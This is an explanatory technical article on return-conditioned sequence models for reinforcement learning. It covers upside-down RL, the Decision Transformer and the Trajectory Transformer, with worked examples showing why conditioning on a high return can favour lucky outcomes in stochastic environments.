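# Return-conditioned sequence models: control by conditional prediction, and where it fails

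## Trajectories, returns and learning from logged data

Return-conditioned sequence models are machine-learning models that choose actions by prediction. A developer trains the model on scored records of past attempts at a task, so that it learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the score. The developer then gives it the current situation and a high score. The model outputs the actions that tended to precede such a score in the records, and the system carries out one of them. The Decision Transformer of 2021 is the best-known example.

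Return-conditioned sequence models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that act over many steps and receive rewards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) gives the traditional view of the field as "the art of learning by trial and error", in which an agent tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts towards those that brought higher rewards. Return-conditioned models share the field's vocabulary but learn from what other agents have already done instead of trying actions themselves.

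### A robot with two roads

In this example, a delivery robot at a depot has one parcel and two roads to the customer. The safe road is long, and the robot loses 2 points in time and battery on each of its two stretches, then earns 10 points for handing over the parcel. On the risky road, it loses only 1 point before reaching a ford, which floods on half of all days. If the ford is clear, the robot crosses and earns its 10 points. If the robot drives into a flooded ford, it loses 4 points because a truck has to tow it out, and the parcel never arrives.

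A *state* describes the situation at one step, such as "at the depot" or "at the flooded ford". An *action* is what the agent does there, and a *reward* is the number it receives for that step. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from one run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, and the *return-to-go* is the sum from a given step to the end.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Return | Return-to-go at each step |
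|---|---|---|---|
| Safe road | −2, −2, +10 | 6 | 6, 8, 10 |
| Risky road, ford clear | −1, +10 | 9 | 9, 10 |
| Risky road, ford flooded, robot drives in | −1, −4 | −5 | −5, −4 |

Many textbooks give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the factor can be 1 for tasks of known length, which gives the plain sums in the table.

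A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the logged data. Suppose a dispatcher has sent the robot out 1,000 times, flipping a coin each time to pick the road, and that the robot drove into the water every time it found the ford flooded. The log then holds about 500 safe trips, 250 lucky crossings and 250 tows. Real logs are rarely this simple. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the data may come from people, hand-written controllers or several policies at once, which makes the behaviour policy hard to estimate.

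The transitions on the safe road are *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The risky road has a *stochastic* transition, because driving towards the ford leads to a clear ford on some days and a flooded one on others. Last night's rain may already have determined which it will be, but the outcome is still random for a robot that cannot observe the ford from the depot.

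The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor, one from the policy and one from the environment. Writing s for states, a for actions, π for the policy and P for the environment's transition probabilities:

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The probability of a tow is ½ (the coin picks the risky road) × ½ (the ford floods) × 1 (the robot drives in), or ¼. A new policy can change the π factors but not the P factors, so the robot can choose the risky road but can't control whether the ford floods.

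Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the policy with the highest *expected return*, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. The safe road always yields 6. The risky road, driven as in the log, has an expected return of ½ × 9 + ½ × (−5) = 2. The safe road is therefore the right choice, even though the highest return in the log, 9, came from a lucky run on the risky road.

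### Values and dynamic programming

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The depot has a value of 4 under the coin-flipping policy, the average of 6 for the safe road and 2 for the risky one. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the state's value under the same policy, so the safe road has an advantage of +2 and the risky road −2.

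These figures assume that the robot goes on driving into floods. Suppose it could also turn back at the ford and go home for 1 point, with the parcel undelivered. *Dynamic programming* works out what the best policy would do by computing values backwards, from the ends of runs to their beginnings. In the form that Murphy gives as Bellman's optimality equation (without the discount factor), the best achievable value of a state is

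V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where R is the expected reward for the step, s′ is a possible next state and the sum runs over all of them. At the flooded ford, turning back (−1) beats driving in (−4), so that state is worth −1. The clear ford is worth 10. One step earlier, the risky road is worth −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 3.5, which is better than the log suggested but still short of 6.

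Dynamic programming works step by step, so it can find a good route even if no complete trajectory in the log is good. Suppose one logged trajectory earns high reward up to the halfway point and then does badly, while another earns little reward on the way to the same point and then finishes well. Dynamic programming can combine the good start with the good finish, though no logged trajectory contains both. Researchers call this *stitching*, and Prudencio and colleagues list it among the main reasons to prefer reinforcement learning to simply copying the logged behavior.

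The equation requires the transition probabilities, which the robot's owner will usually not know. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses recorded steps instead. For each step, it moves the estimated value Q(s, a) slightly towards the observed reward plus the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. The steps can come from any source, including old logs. Murphy states that, when a table stores every value, the estimates are guaranteed to become correct provided the data cover every action in every state again and again. A log in which no robot ever turned back at the flooded ford does not meet this condition.

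### When the log is all there is

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed log, with no new interaction. It is useful in settings such as medicine and driving, where testing a half-trained policy could hurt people, but hospitals and car makers may already have plenty of records. However, the log contains no evidence about actions that nobody took.

A table of values could leave those entries blank, but a neural network outputs a value for every action, including untried ones. Suppose it estimates the value of turning back at the flooded ford as 12, when the true value is −1. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over actions, so it uses the 12. This raises the estimated value of the risky road to −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 10, above the safe road's 6. The resulting policy therefore takes the risky road, although its average return there is only 3.5.

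Such a network can be expected to make some estimates too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would turn back once, receive −1 and correct the estimate, but offline it cannot try the action. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranks this effect among the largest obstacles to using approximate dynamic programming on logged data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) states that the standard stabilising tricks from the online setting reduce the overestimation only slightly. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing the update with actions whose estimated values are less uncertain.

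Most remedies make the learner more cautious. Some keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Conservative Q-learning pushes down the estimated values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up those of logged actions. Other methods subtract a penalty wherever the estimates are uncertain. However, a policy kept close to a mediocre log cannot become much better than the log. Another method estimates only the behaviour policy's values, without guessing about untried actions, and then improves on that policy once. One improvement is enough for the robot, because the safe road already has the higher value, 6 compared with 2.

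*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the logged action in each state, as one would train any classifier. It estimates no values and takes no maximum over untried actions, so this kind of overestimation cannot arise. But a perfect clone of the coin-flipping dispatcher still flips a coin and averages 4. Return-conditioned models are trained the same way but also take the return as an input, which is meant to let them copy only the better behaviour in the log.

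### Next-token prediction and teacher forcing

The models that made this idea popular borrow their training from language models. A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the model to maximise

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

over real text, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens that actually occurred. Suppose the model gives the true third token a probability of only 1 per cent. Training counts that as a large error, and then the prediction of the fourth token starts from the true third token anyway. The model's own guess never enters the context. This is *teacher forcing*, a technique that *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is also convenient. A transformer, the type of neural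 network behind current language models, can take in a whole sequence at once, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each prediction. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) calls it the implicit standard for such models.

When the trained model generates text, it has no true past to predict from. It appends each token it produces to the context and predicts the next one from the result, so its own output gradually becomes its input. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses the need to distinguish this procedure from prediction given the true past, since both are called next-token prediction.

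A trajectory is also a sequence, and the same training works on it. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on simulated traffic, states that behaviour cloning on logged data is teacher forcing, because every prediction starts from a logged history. The robot's model learns what to do at the ford from histories in which an earlier robot took the risky road, and none of those histories contain its own choices.

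*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which trains a driving policy in a simulator, describes how small errors can grow. Training minimises error in states the expert visited, but a slightly wrong turn of the wheel brings the learner into one the expert never visited, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Low error on held-out expert data is therefore necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

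### Two senses of "closed loop"

Engineers call a system closed-loop when its outputs affect its later inputs. In discussions of learned policies, the term has two meanings, and a model can be closed-loop in one sense and open-loop in the other.

In one sense, the distinction between closed-loop and open-loop control concerns execution. A closed-loop agent observes each new state before it acts. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with an open-loop controller, which carries out a fixed sequence of actions without receiving observations. Open-loop control needs no sensors and can be much cheaper. It may perform as well as closed-loop control in a deterministic environment, but it can do much worse when outcomes are random. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Moving down first guarantees 20. Moving up first leads to one of two states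 with equal probability. The second move must be up in one state and down in the other to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. A fixed plan that starts with up therefore averages 15, so the best fixed plan starts with down and earns 20. An agent that observes the state before its second move can start with up and earn 30 every time.

In the other sense, which concerns training, the loop is closed if the learner's own actions produce the data it learns from. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, isolated the effect with two identical small networks that had to learn to steer a moving mass to a target while observing only its position. One network learned by steering, so its output pushed the mass and the mass's new position became its next input. The other learned to imitate a trained teacher's responses to random inputs, and its outputs had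 no effect on the mass during training. Partway through training, the imitator's performance on the real task collapsed and then recovered, while its imitation error improved only slightly. The two networks ended up similar, but during training the imitation error was a poor guide to how well the imitator could steer. Random inputs make this a harsher test than a log of real runs, but in both cases the imitator learns from data that its own outputs don't affect.

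Return-conditioned models are closed-loop in execution. The robot reaches the ford and observes whether it is flooded before the model predicts an action. Offline training is open-loop, because the log was complete before the model produced anything. In imitation learning, the Dagger algorithm narrows this gap between training and execution by running the current policy, recording the states it reaches, having an expert label each state with the right action, and retraining on the enlarged dataset. A developer can also train a policy on the log and then let it continue learning from its own runs, although Murphy reports that most offline methods get worse at the switch because the new experience differs so much from the log.

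## Three methods that turn control into sequence prediction

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published three methods that control an agent with a model trained only to predict records of behaviour. Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a network to output the action that accompanied a given reward over a given time. The Decision Transformer does much the same, but it uses a longer history and learns from a fixed log. The Trajectory Transformer predicts whole trajectories, including the environment's responses, and a search picks out one with high reward. All three use ordinary supervised training, as behaviour cloning does, which does not itself favour high rewards. The first two methods therefore take a high target reward as an input, and the third relies on the search.

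### Upside-down reinforcement learning

In Q-learning, the value function takes a state and an action and outputs an expected return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposes swapping the roles of the action and the return. The network receives the state and a *command*, consisting of a desired reward and a time limit for earning it, and outputs an action rather than a predicted reward.

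The training examples come from relabelling old runs. Between any two moments in a run, the agent earned some amount of reward in some number of steps, so its action at the earlier moment is a valid response to the command "earn this much in this many steps". In the delivery robot's safe run, the rewards were −2, −2 and +10. At the depot, "take the safe road" becomes the correct output for three commands (−2 in one step, −4 in two and 6 in three). The second stretch supplies two more examples (−2 in one step, 8 in two) and the handover supplies one (10 in one step). The number of examples grows with the square of the run's length, and Schmidhuber puts it at roughly half a million for a run of 1,000 steps. Runs that earned little are useful too, because they supply examples for commands with low reward targets.

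Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built the first working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They call the trained network a behaviour function and illustrate it with a tiny deterministic environment. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point. Another action earns 1 point and ends the run. The first action is the right response to the command "2 points in one step". The right action for earning 1 point depends on the time limit, because the second action earns it in one step and the first earns it in two (2 − 1 = 1).

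Several actions may fit the same command. Training then pushes the network's output towards the proportions in the data:

B(a | s, r, h) = N(s, a, r, h) / N(s, r, h)

Here N(s, r, h) is the number of recorded segments that start in state s and earn reward r in h steps, and N(s, a, r, h) is the number of those that begin with action a. If half the recorded routes around an obstacle went left and half went right, at equal cost, the network learns to go each way half the time. A table of these counts would be useless for a command that no segment matches. A neural network outputs something for every command, and the method relies on that output being sensible. (For chancy environments, Schmidhuber suggested stating the commands in expected rewards.)

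Schmidhuber also described a variant that learns commands of the form "earn more than this". The program labels a segment with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward it earned, and switches on an extra input that means "more than". Many more behaviours satisfy such a command than satisfy an exact one.

In principle, a network could learn to obey every achievable command from purely random behaviour, given enough of it. In practice random behaviour rarely earns much, so Srivastava and colleagues alternate between training and acting:

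1. The agent fills a store with episodes (complete runs) of random actions.
2. The network trains on the stored episodes. To keep things simple, it uses only segments that run to the end of an episode, so the desired reward is always a return-to-go.
3. The program selects the stored episodes with the highest returns. Their average length becomes the new time limit. It draws the desired return at random from a range that starts at their average and ends one standard deviation above it.
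4. The agent acts on these commands, and the new episodes go into the store, which holds a few hundred at most and discards those with the lowest returns. The cycle then returns to step 2.

If the best episodes averaged 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, the next commands set a desired reward between 100 and 120. After every action, the program updates the command by subtracting the reward just received from the desired reward and one step from the time limit.

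The training step treats a command for 20 points and a command for 120 points alike. Improvement comes from the other steps, which discard poor episodes and command slightly higher returns than the agent usually earns. A higher command does not guarantee a better episode, because the network has to generalise from the returns in its training data. Srivastava and colleagues credit randomness in their test environments with helping the agent discover new behaviour by chance. Because the agent's own actions produce its training data, this method is closed-loop in training as well as in execution.

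### The first experiments and a parallel invention

Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with two standard algorithms: DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and A2C, which adjusts a policy directly with the help of a learned value function. They gave each method ten million steps per task and repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

In LunarLander, the agent lands a small spacecraft. A successful landing earns 100 to 140 points, and a near-optimal policy earns more than 200. The upside-down agents reliably learned to land, but some stopped improving at lower scores, and on average they did worse than both rival methods. They comfortably beat both on TakeCover, a game in which the agent dodges fireballs and earns 1 point for every step it survives.

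The researchers suspected that LunarLander's frequent rewards suited the older algorithms, so they changed the task to give the agent its whole return at the last step. The same actions still earned the same total, but the ranking reversed, and the upside-down agents learned faster and more reliably than DQN and A2C. This fits how the methods work, since an algorithm based on dynamic programming has to carry a late reward back through the estimated values of all the earlier states, while relabelling attaches the return to every step of the run at once.

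The team also tested whether the trained agents achieved the commanded return. On both versions of LunarLander, some agents' returns followed the desired return closely. Another agent landed well under almost any command and scored low only when the command was very low. On TakeCover, no command could bring the return below about 200, because the early fireballs are too easy to dodge.

An agent can ignore its command because supervised training doesn't force the network to use that input. Early in training, when the recorded behaviour is all similar, the state alone predicts the action fairly well. Srivastava and colleagues addressed this by having the command multiply the network's internal signals instead of just adding it as another input.

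Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method independently, and also found that multiplying worked better. Their paper contains a derivation that shows where the optimisation in such a method takes place. Suppose one wants the highest expected return from a policy whose trajectories must stay statistically close to those already collected. Writing τ for a trajectory, Z for its return and p for the collected data, the solution has the form

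p*(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) × exp(Z/β)

where β controls how far the policy may move. This splits into two parts:

p*(τ | Z) = p(τ | Z)  and  p*(Z) ∝ p(Z) × exp(Z/β)

Trajectories with the same return keep the relative probabilities they had in the data, which supervised learning can estimate. Only the distribution of returns shifts upwards, so all of the improvement comes from the choice of target return. The derivation then obtains a policy by assuming that the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the target. This assumption holds in a deterministic environment but not on the robot's risky road.

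Kumar and colleagues found that the version conditioned on returns learned to land the spacecraft in LunarLander but did worse on all four benchmark tasks than a version conditioned on estimated advantages. The advantage-conditioned version scored 238 on LunarLander, compared with around 150 in the first report on upside-down reinforcement learning. When the team trained on fixed logs from a mediocre policy, the return-conditioned version did about as well as behaviour cloning, so conditioning on a target return had improved performance by almost nothing. They acknowledged that their methods still did worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

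A mismatch between training and execution may explain part of the weak result. Srivastava and colleagues noted in a later version of their report that the return-conditioned variant trained on returns-to-go but kept its target fixed for a whole episode when acting. Suppose a task gives 1 point per step for 100 steps. In training, a state with ten steps left always comes with a return-to-go of 10. In execution, it comes with the original target of 100, a combination absent from the training data. Subtracting each reward from the target keeps the inputs consistent with training.

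### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took up the same idea for offline learning and replaced the small network with a transformer of the kind used for language. The model sees a stretch of history instead of a single state. The time limit disappears from the command, which leaves only the return-to-go. A trajectory becomes the sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

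where Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the model has to choose an action in light of what should happen later, and past rewards carry no such instruction.

Each step contributes three tokens, and the model receives the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for video games. A learned embedding of the time step is added to each token. From each state token, the model predicts the action that followed, and the loss measures only the error in that prediction. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions, such as pressing buttons on a game controller, and squared error for continuous actions, such as applying force to a joint. Training the model to predict states and returns as well did not improve its performance.

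To use the model, a developer picks a target return. The model receives the target and the current state and outputs an action. The robot carries it out and receives a reward. The program subtracts that reward from the target and adds the new state to the history, and the model predicts the next action. With a target of 6 at the depot, the delivery robot takes the safe road, because every logged run with a return of 6 did so. It loses 2 points on the first stretch, so the target becomes 6 − (−2) = 8. After the second stretch the target is 10, the value of the handover. The sequence 6, 8, 10 matches the returns-to-go in the log.

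An unexpected result breaks this match. If the robot loses 5 points to roadworks on the first stretch, the subtraction raises the target to 11, but no logged run earned more than 8 from there, so the model would have to extrapolate. Srivastava and colleagues had encountered the same problem and capped the desired return at the highest the environment allows. This prevents the worst cases but would not help a robot whose cap is well above what it can still earn.

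The system never compares two actions by their values. Only the target return, which the developer chooses, directs it toward high returns. Chen and colleagues set this target by hand. For most simulated robots they used the return of an expert policy, but for one of them, HalfCheetah, half the expert return worked better. For two video games they set the target to about five times the highest return in the log. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) still lists setting this target among the method's critical issues.

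The longer memory greatly improved video game scores. With only the current step as input, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. The drop was surprising because each state already contained several recent frames, which is normally enough to choose an action in these games. Chen and colleagues suggest that the log mixes many policies, and that the history lets the model infer which policy it is continuing.

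### A shortest path learned from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce their method with the task of reaching a goal in a network of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps still needed, and the shortest path has the highest return. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, so no logged agent was trying to do well.

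A target return would give away part of the answer here, since the developer would have to know the length of the shortest path. The model in this experiment therefore also predicts returns-to-go. At each node it gives a probability to every possible number of remaining steps k, based on the walks it has seen. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that favours short paths:

weight(k) ∝ (T + 1 − k)¹⁰

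With a maximum length T of 10, a two-step path has a weight of 9¹⁰ and a five-step path 6¹⁰, a ratio of about 58. If the model gives five steps 20 times the probability of two, the program will still usually choose two. If the goal is four links away, a well-trained model gives two steps a probability close to zero, so two steps remains unlikely after weighting. The program draws a return from the reweighted probabilities, and the model predicts the action that goes with it.

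The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible and much shorter than the random walks. Most were already in the log as parts of longer walks, so the model only had to select them. The other 15.8 per cent were not part of any logged walk, and the model had combined pieces of logged walks to produce them.

Stitching of this kind depends on generalisation. Suppose one walk goes from S to A and then takes three more steps to the goal, while another starts at D, reaches A, and then goes straight to the goal. The path S, A, goal takes two steps, but no logged walk from S was that short. Dynamic programming would find this path by computing the value of A and then using it at S. The transformer does no such computation, so at some point it must assign a noticeable probability to a return that the history so far makes unlikely, which the weight can then amplify. This worked often enough to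 produce new paths in a small, deterministic graph.

Chen and colleagues correctly present the example as policy improvement without dynamic programming. But the example also used a weight on short paths, which explicitly pushes towards high returns and adjusts that push at every node. Their other experiments had no such weight. In the benchmark tests, the developer gave the model a single target return, which was then updated only by subtracting the rewards received.

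### The scores of 2021

The main benchmark was D4RL, a set of logs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert policy gets 100. Some logs come from a mediocre policy, some from a policy still in training, and some from a mixture of mediocre and expert runs. Chen and colleagues reported average scores over nine combinations of robot and log of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL) and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

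The results on four Atari games were more mixed. The log for each game held 500,000 steps, 1 per cent of the experience a DQN agent collected during training. A score of 100 represents the performance of a professional player.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Same transformer without the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
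| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The last column is behaviour cloning with the same network as the Decision Transformer, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of conditioning on the return. Conditioning nearly doubled the average score on Breakout, though the scores varied widely across the three training runs. It helped moderately on Pong and slightly on Seaquest. On Qbert it made no clear difference, and both methods scored far below CQL. The D4RL comparison isolates this effect less well because its behaviour cloning used a simpler network, which the team had found worked better for cloning.

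The Decision Transformer's clearest advantage over dynamic programming appeared when rewards came late. In the game Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, and it receives a single reward at the end. Random behaviour succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues also repeated some of the D4RL tests with the whole return moved to the last step. On the mixed log for Hopper, a one-legged robot, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107.

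Changing the target return also changed the return the model achieved, across a wide range of targets. On Pong and two of the simulated robots, the achieved return nearly matched the target. On Seaquest, the model could exceed the best run in the log when the target was higher than that run's return. On other tasks, raising the target eventually stopped improving the return.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the Decision Transformer does well without the cautious corrections that offline Q-learning needs because, like behaviour cloning, it takes no maximum over estimated values. It therefore cannot choose an action because its value was overestimated. This explains how the method avoids one kind of mistake, but it does not show that the actions that preceded high returns in the log also cause high returns.

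*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tests Decision Transformer against CQL and another value-based method on continuous control. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* adds a much simpler method to the comparison, cloning only the best runs.

### The Trajectory Transformer

Janner, Li and Levine (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer at almost the same time, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. It is also a transformer trained on logged trajectories, but it predicts states and rewards as well as actions. Given the start of a trajectory, it can therefore generate both the agent's later actions and the environment's responses.

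A language model chooses its next token from a fixed vocabulary, but the position of a robot's joint is a continuous number. The Trajectory Transformer therefore divides the range of each number into 100 bins and uses the bin as the token. The bins either have equal widths (uniform bins) or hold equal shares of the data (quantile bins), and quantile bins are narrower where data are dense. A robot described by eight numbers and moved by two motors needs 12 tokens per step, compared with three in the Decision Transformer. Eight of the 12 are for the state, two are for the action, and one each is for the reward and the return-to-go.

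Training maximises the log-probability of all these tokens with ordinary teacher forcing. Leaving out the return-to-go, the sum over steps is

Σ [ log p(sₜ | past) + log p(aₜ | sₜ, past) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, past) ]

The state and action terms are each a sum over the individual numbers that make up the state or action, and the model predicts each number from those before it. This lets it represent outcomes that a single bell curve can't, such as a robot that either keeps its balance or falls.

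Janner and colleagues first tested the model as a predictor. They trained it on runs of a simulated humanoid and let it generate 100 steps with no further input from the simulator. The generated motion looked the same as a real run. The predictions of a standard one-step model became physically implausible after a few dozen steps, because each small error fed into the next prediction. A version of the new model that saw only the previous step did about as well as the full version, which suggests that the advantage came mainly from the architecture and the fine-grained treatment of each number, not from longer memory. Memory became important when the team randomly hid half of the state information.

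To choose actions with the model, Janner and colleagues adapted *beam search*, a method that language programs use to find a likely sentence. The program keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, extends each with possible next words, keeps the most likely results and repeats. In the adapted version, the model still generates likely continuations, but the program keeps those with the highest total of reward so far and predicted future reward. In the main experiments it kept 256 candidates and looked 15 steps ahead. The robot carries out the first action of the best candidate, then the program discards the rest of the plan and searches again from the observed next state.

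This is an explicit search for high reward, although the model was trained only to predict. The program limits the search by drawing actions from the most probable fifth of the tokens and considering only the most likely next state for each action. Candidates therefore stay close to logged behaviour, so the search is less likely to find a strange action whose predicted reward is far too high. A planner that could try any sequence of actions would be much more likely to find one, as offline Q-learning is.

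The predicted reward-to-go accounts for rewards beyond the search's 15 steps. Without it, a robot might take a small reward now and end up somewhere useless. However, the prediction estimates what the logged agents would go on to earn, and they may act worse than the planner. At the delivery depot, it would be 4, the average under the coin-flipping dispatcher, even if the planner would always take the safe road and earn 6. Janner and colleagues accept this because the prediction only guides the search and does not choose the action alone. It is also easy to learn, since each logged run supplies the true value without dynamic programming.

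On the nine D4RL combinations, the model averaged 78.9 with quantile bins and 72.6 with uniform ones. Almost all of the gap came from the mixed log for HalfCheetah, where the model scored 95.0 with quantile bins and 40.8 with uniform ones. The robot's speeds in that log cover such a wide range that the uniform bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements.

The same table puts CQL at 77.6, well above the 63.9 in the Decision Transformer paper. Both teams copied the CQL numbers from other publications. Chen and colleagues used the original CQL paper, and Janner and colleagues a later one that reported much better results, including 95.0 instead of 48.6 for Hopper on the log of a policy in training. On the newer figures, the Decision Transformer's lead of 11 points over CQL becomes a deficit of 3. (Behaviour cloning also moves, from 46.4 to 47.7, but only because the earlier paper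 appears to have swapped two averages.)

The methods differ more on AntMaze, a harder test in which a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. Many logged runs never reach the goal, so the learner has to combine pieces of several runs that each earned no reward. The predicted reward-to-go gives too little information to guide a search, so Janner and colleagues replaced it with a value function from implicit Q-learning, an offline method that uses dynamic programming.

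| Method | Average on the robot logs | Average on AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 11.8 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | – | 63.2 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 | – |
| Trajectory Transformer with the learned value function | – | 84.0 |

The Decision Transformer scored 59.2 in the smallest maze and zero in all the others. It needs complete, successful runs to learn from, and the logs for the larger mazes contained too few. The system that combined search with a value function also beat the method that provided the value function, so the search contributed to the result. But adding the value function reintroduced dynamic programming, and Janner and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be the most practical form of control by sequence prediction.

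The same model can pursue a goal without any rewards. The team put the desired final state at the start of the sequence, so that every later prediction could depend on it, and then used beam search to find the most likely trajectory. After training on runs through randomly generated mazes, this version reached 94 per cent of its goals in mazes that were not in its training data.

The search is too slow to control most machines in real time, since choosing one action could take several seconds when the history was long. Two years later, in the doctoral thesis *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) attributed the method's strength largely to the accuracy of its predictions and its weaknesses largely to beam search. Janner argued that a better model would not remove the difficulty entirely, because a powerful search can exploit any errors that remain in a learned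 model. The thesis then presents a different kind of model that generates a whole plan at once and refines it, so that predicting and planning become nearly the same operation.

The table compares the three methods in the forms tested in the original experiments.

| | Upside-down reinforcement learning | Decision Transformer | Trajectory Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agent's own best episodes, continually renewed | A fixed log | A fixed log |
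| Input when acting | Current state, desired return, time left | Recent states and actions, with the target return-to-go at each step | Recent states, actions and rewards |
| What the model predicts | The next action | The next action | States, actions, rewards and returns-to-go |
| After each action | Subtract the reward and one time step from the command | Subtract the reward from the target | Search again from the new state |
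| Source of the push towards high reward | Keeping the best episodes and asking for slightly more | The developer's choice of target | Beam search over predicted trajectories |

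## Why conditioning on a high return selects for luck

Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer both train a network to predict which action came before a given return. The best action is the one with the highest average return. In a stochastic environment, the predicted action can differ from the best one because part of a return may be *luck*, meaning that it comes from chance in the environment and not from the agent's actions.

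### What the network learns to output

Suppose the log is unlimited and the network fits it perfectly. Take all the logged runs that passed through state s and earned a return-to-go of R from there. The network's probability for action a is the share of those runs in which the agent took a. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write this share as

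π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β is the behaviour policy, P(R | s, a) is the probability that a logged run earns R after taking a in s, and P(R | s) is the probability that it earns R after passing through s, whatever action it takes there. The formula covers the Decision Transformer if s includes the recent history as well as the current state. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula therefore shifts β's probabilities towards actions that were more often followed by the target return.

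An action may lead to many different returns, but the formula uses only the probability of the target return, not the action's mean return.

The delivery robot's log shows the consequence. Its highest return is 9, from crossing a clear ford, so a developer might choose 9 as the target. The dispatcher's coin picks the risky road half the time, and half of those runs earn 9, so P(9 | depot) is ¼. The formula gives the risky road a probability of ½ × ½ / ¼ = 1. The safe road gets zero, because it always earns 6 and never 9. The robot then takes the risky road every day and averages 2. If a tow cost 4,000 points instead of 4, the risky road would average about −2,000, and the formula would still give it a probability of 1. (On flooded days, the robot also reaches the ford with a remaining target of 10, which no logged run ever earned from there. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the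 network's output depends on how it extrapolates.)

With a target of 6, the robot would take the safe road every time. The developer can see this from three rows of a table, but in a larger problem it may be hard to tell which returns came from good decisions.

### The gambling example

In the robot's case a better target solves the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed a small gambling task in which the obvious target is also the right one, and conditioning on it still fails. The agent makes a single choice among three actions:

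- The large gamble pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, for an average of −5.
- The small gamble pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5.
- The safe action always pays 1.

The log comes from an agent that chose at random. Suppose it holds 300 plays, 100 of each action. All 100 safe plays paid 1, and so did about 50 of the small gambles, so about a third of the plays that earned 1 were gambles. A model with a target of 1 therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time and the safe action otherwise. It earns ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17 on average, even though the safe action would have earned 1 every time.

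The same calculation works for the other returns in the log:

| Target return | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | −0.17 |
| −6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| −15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

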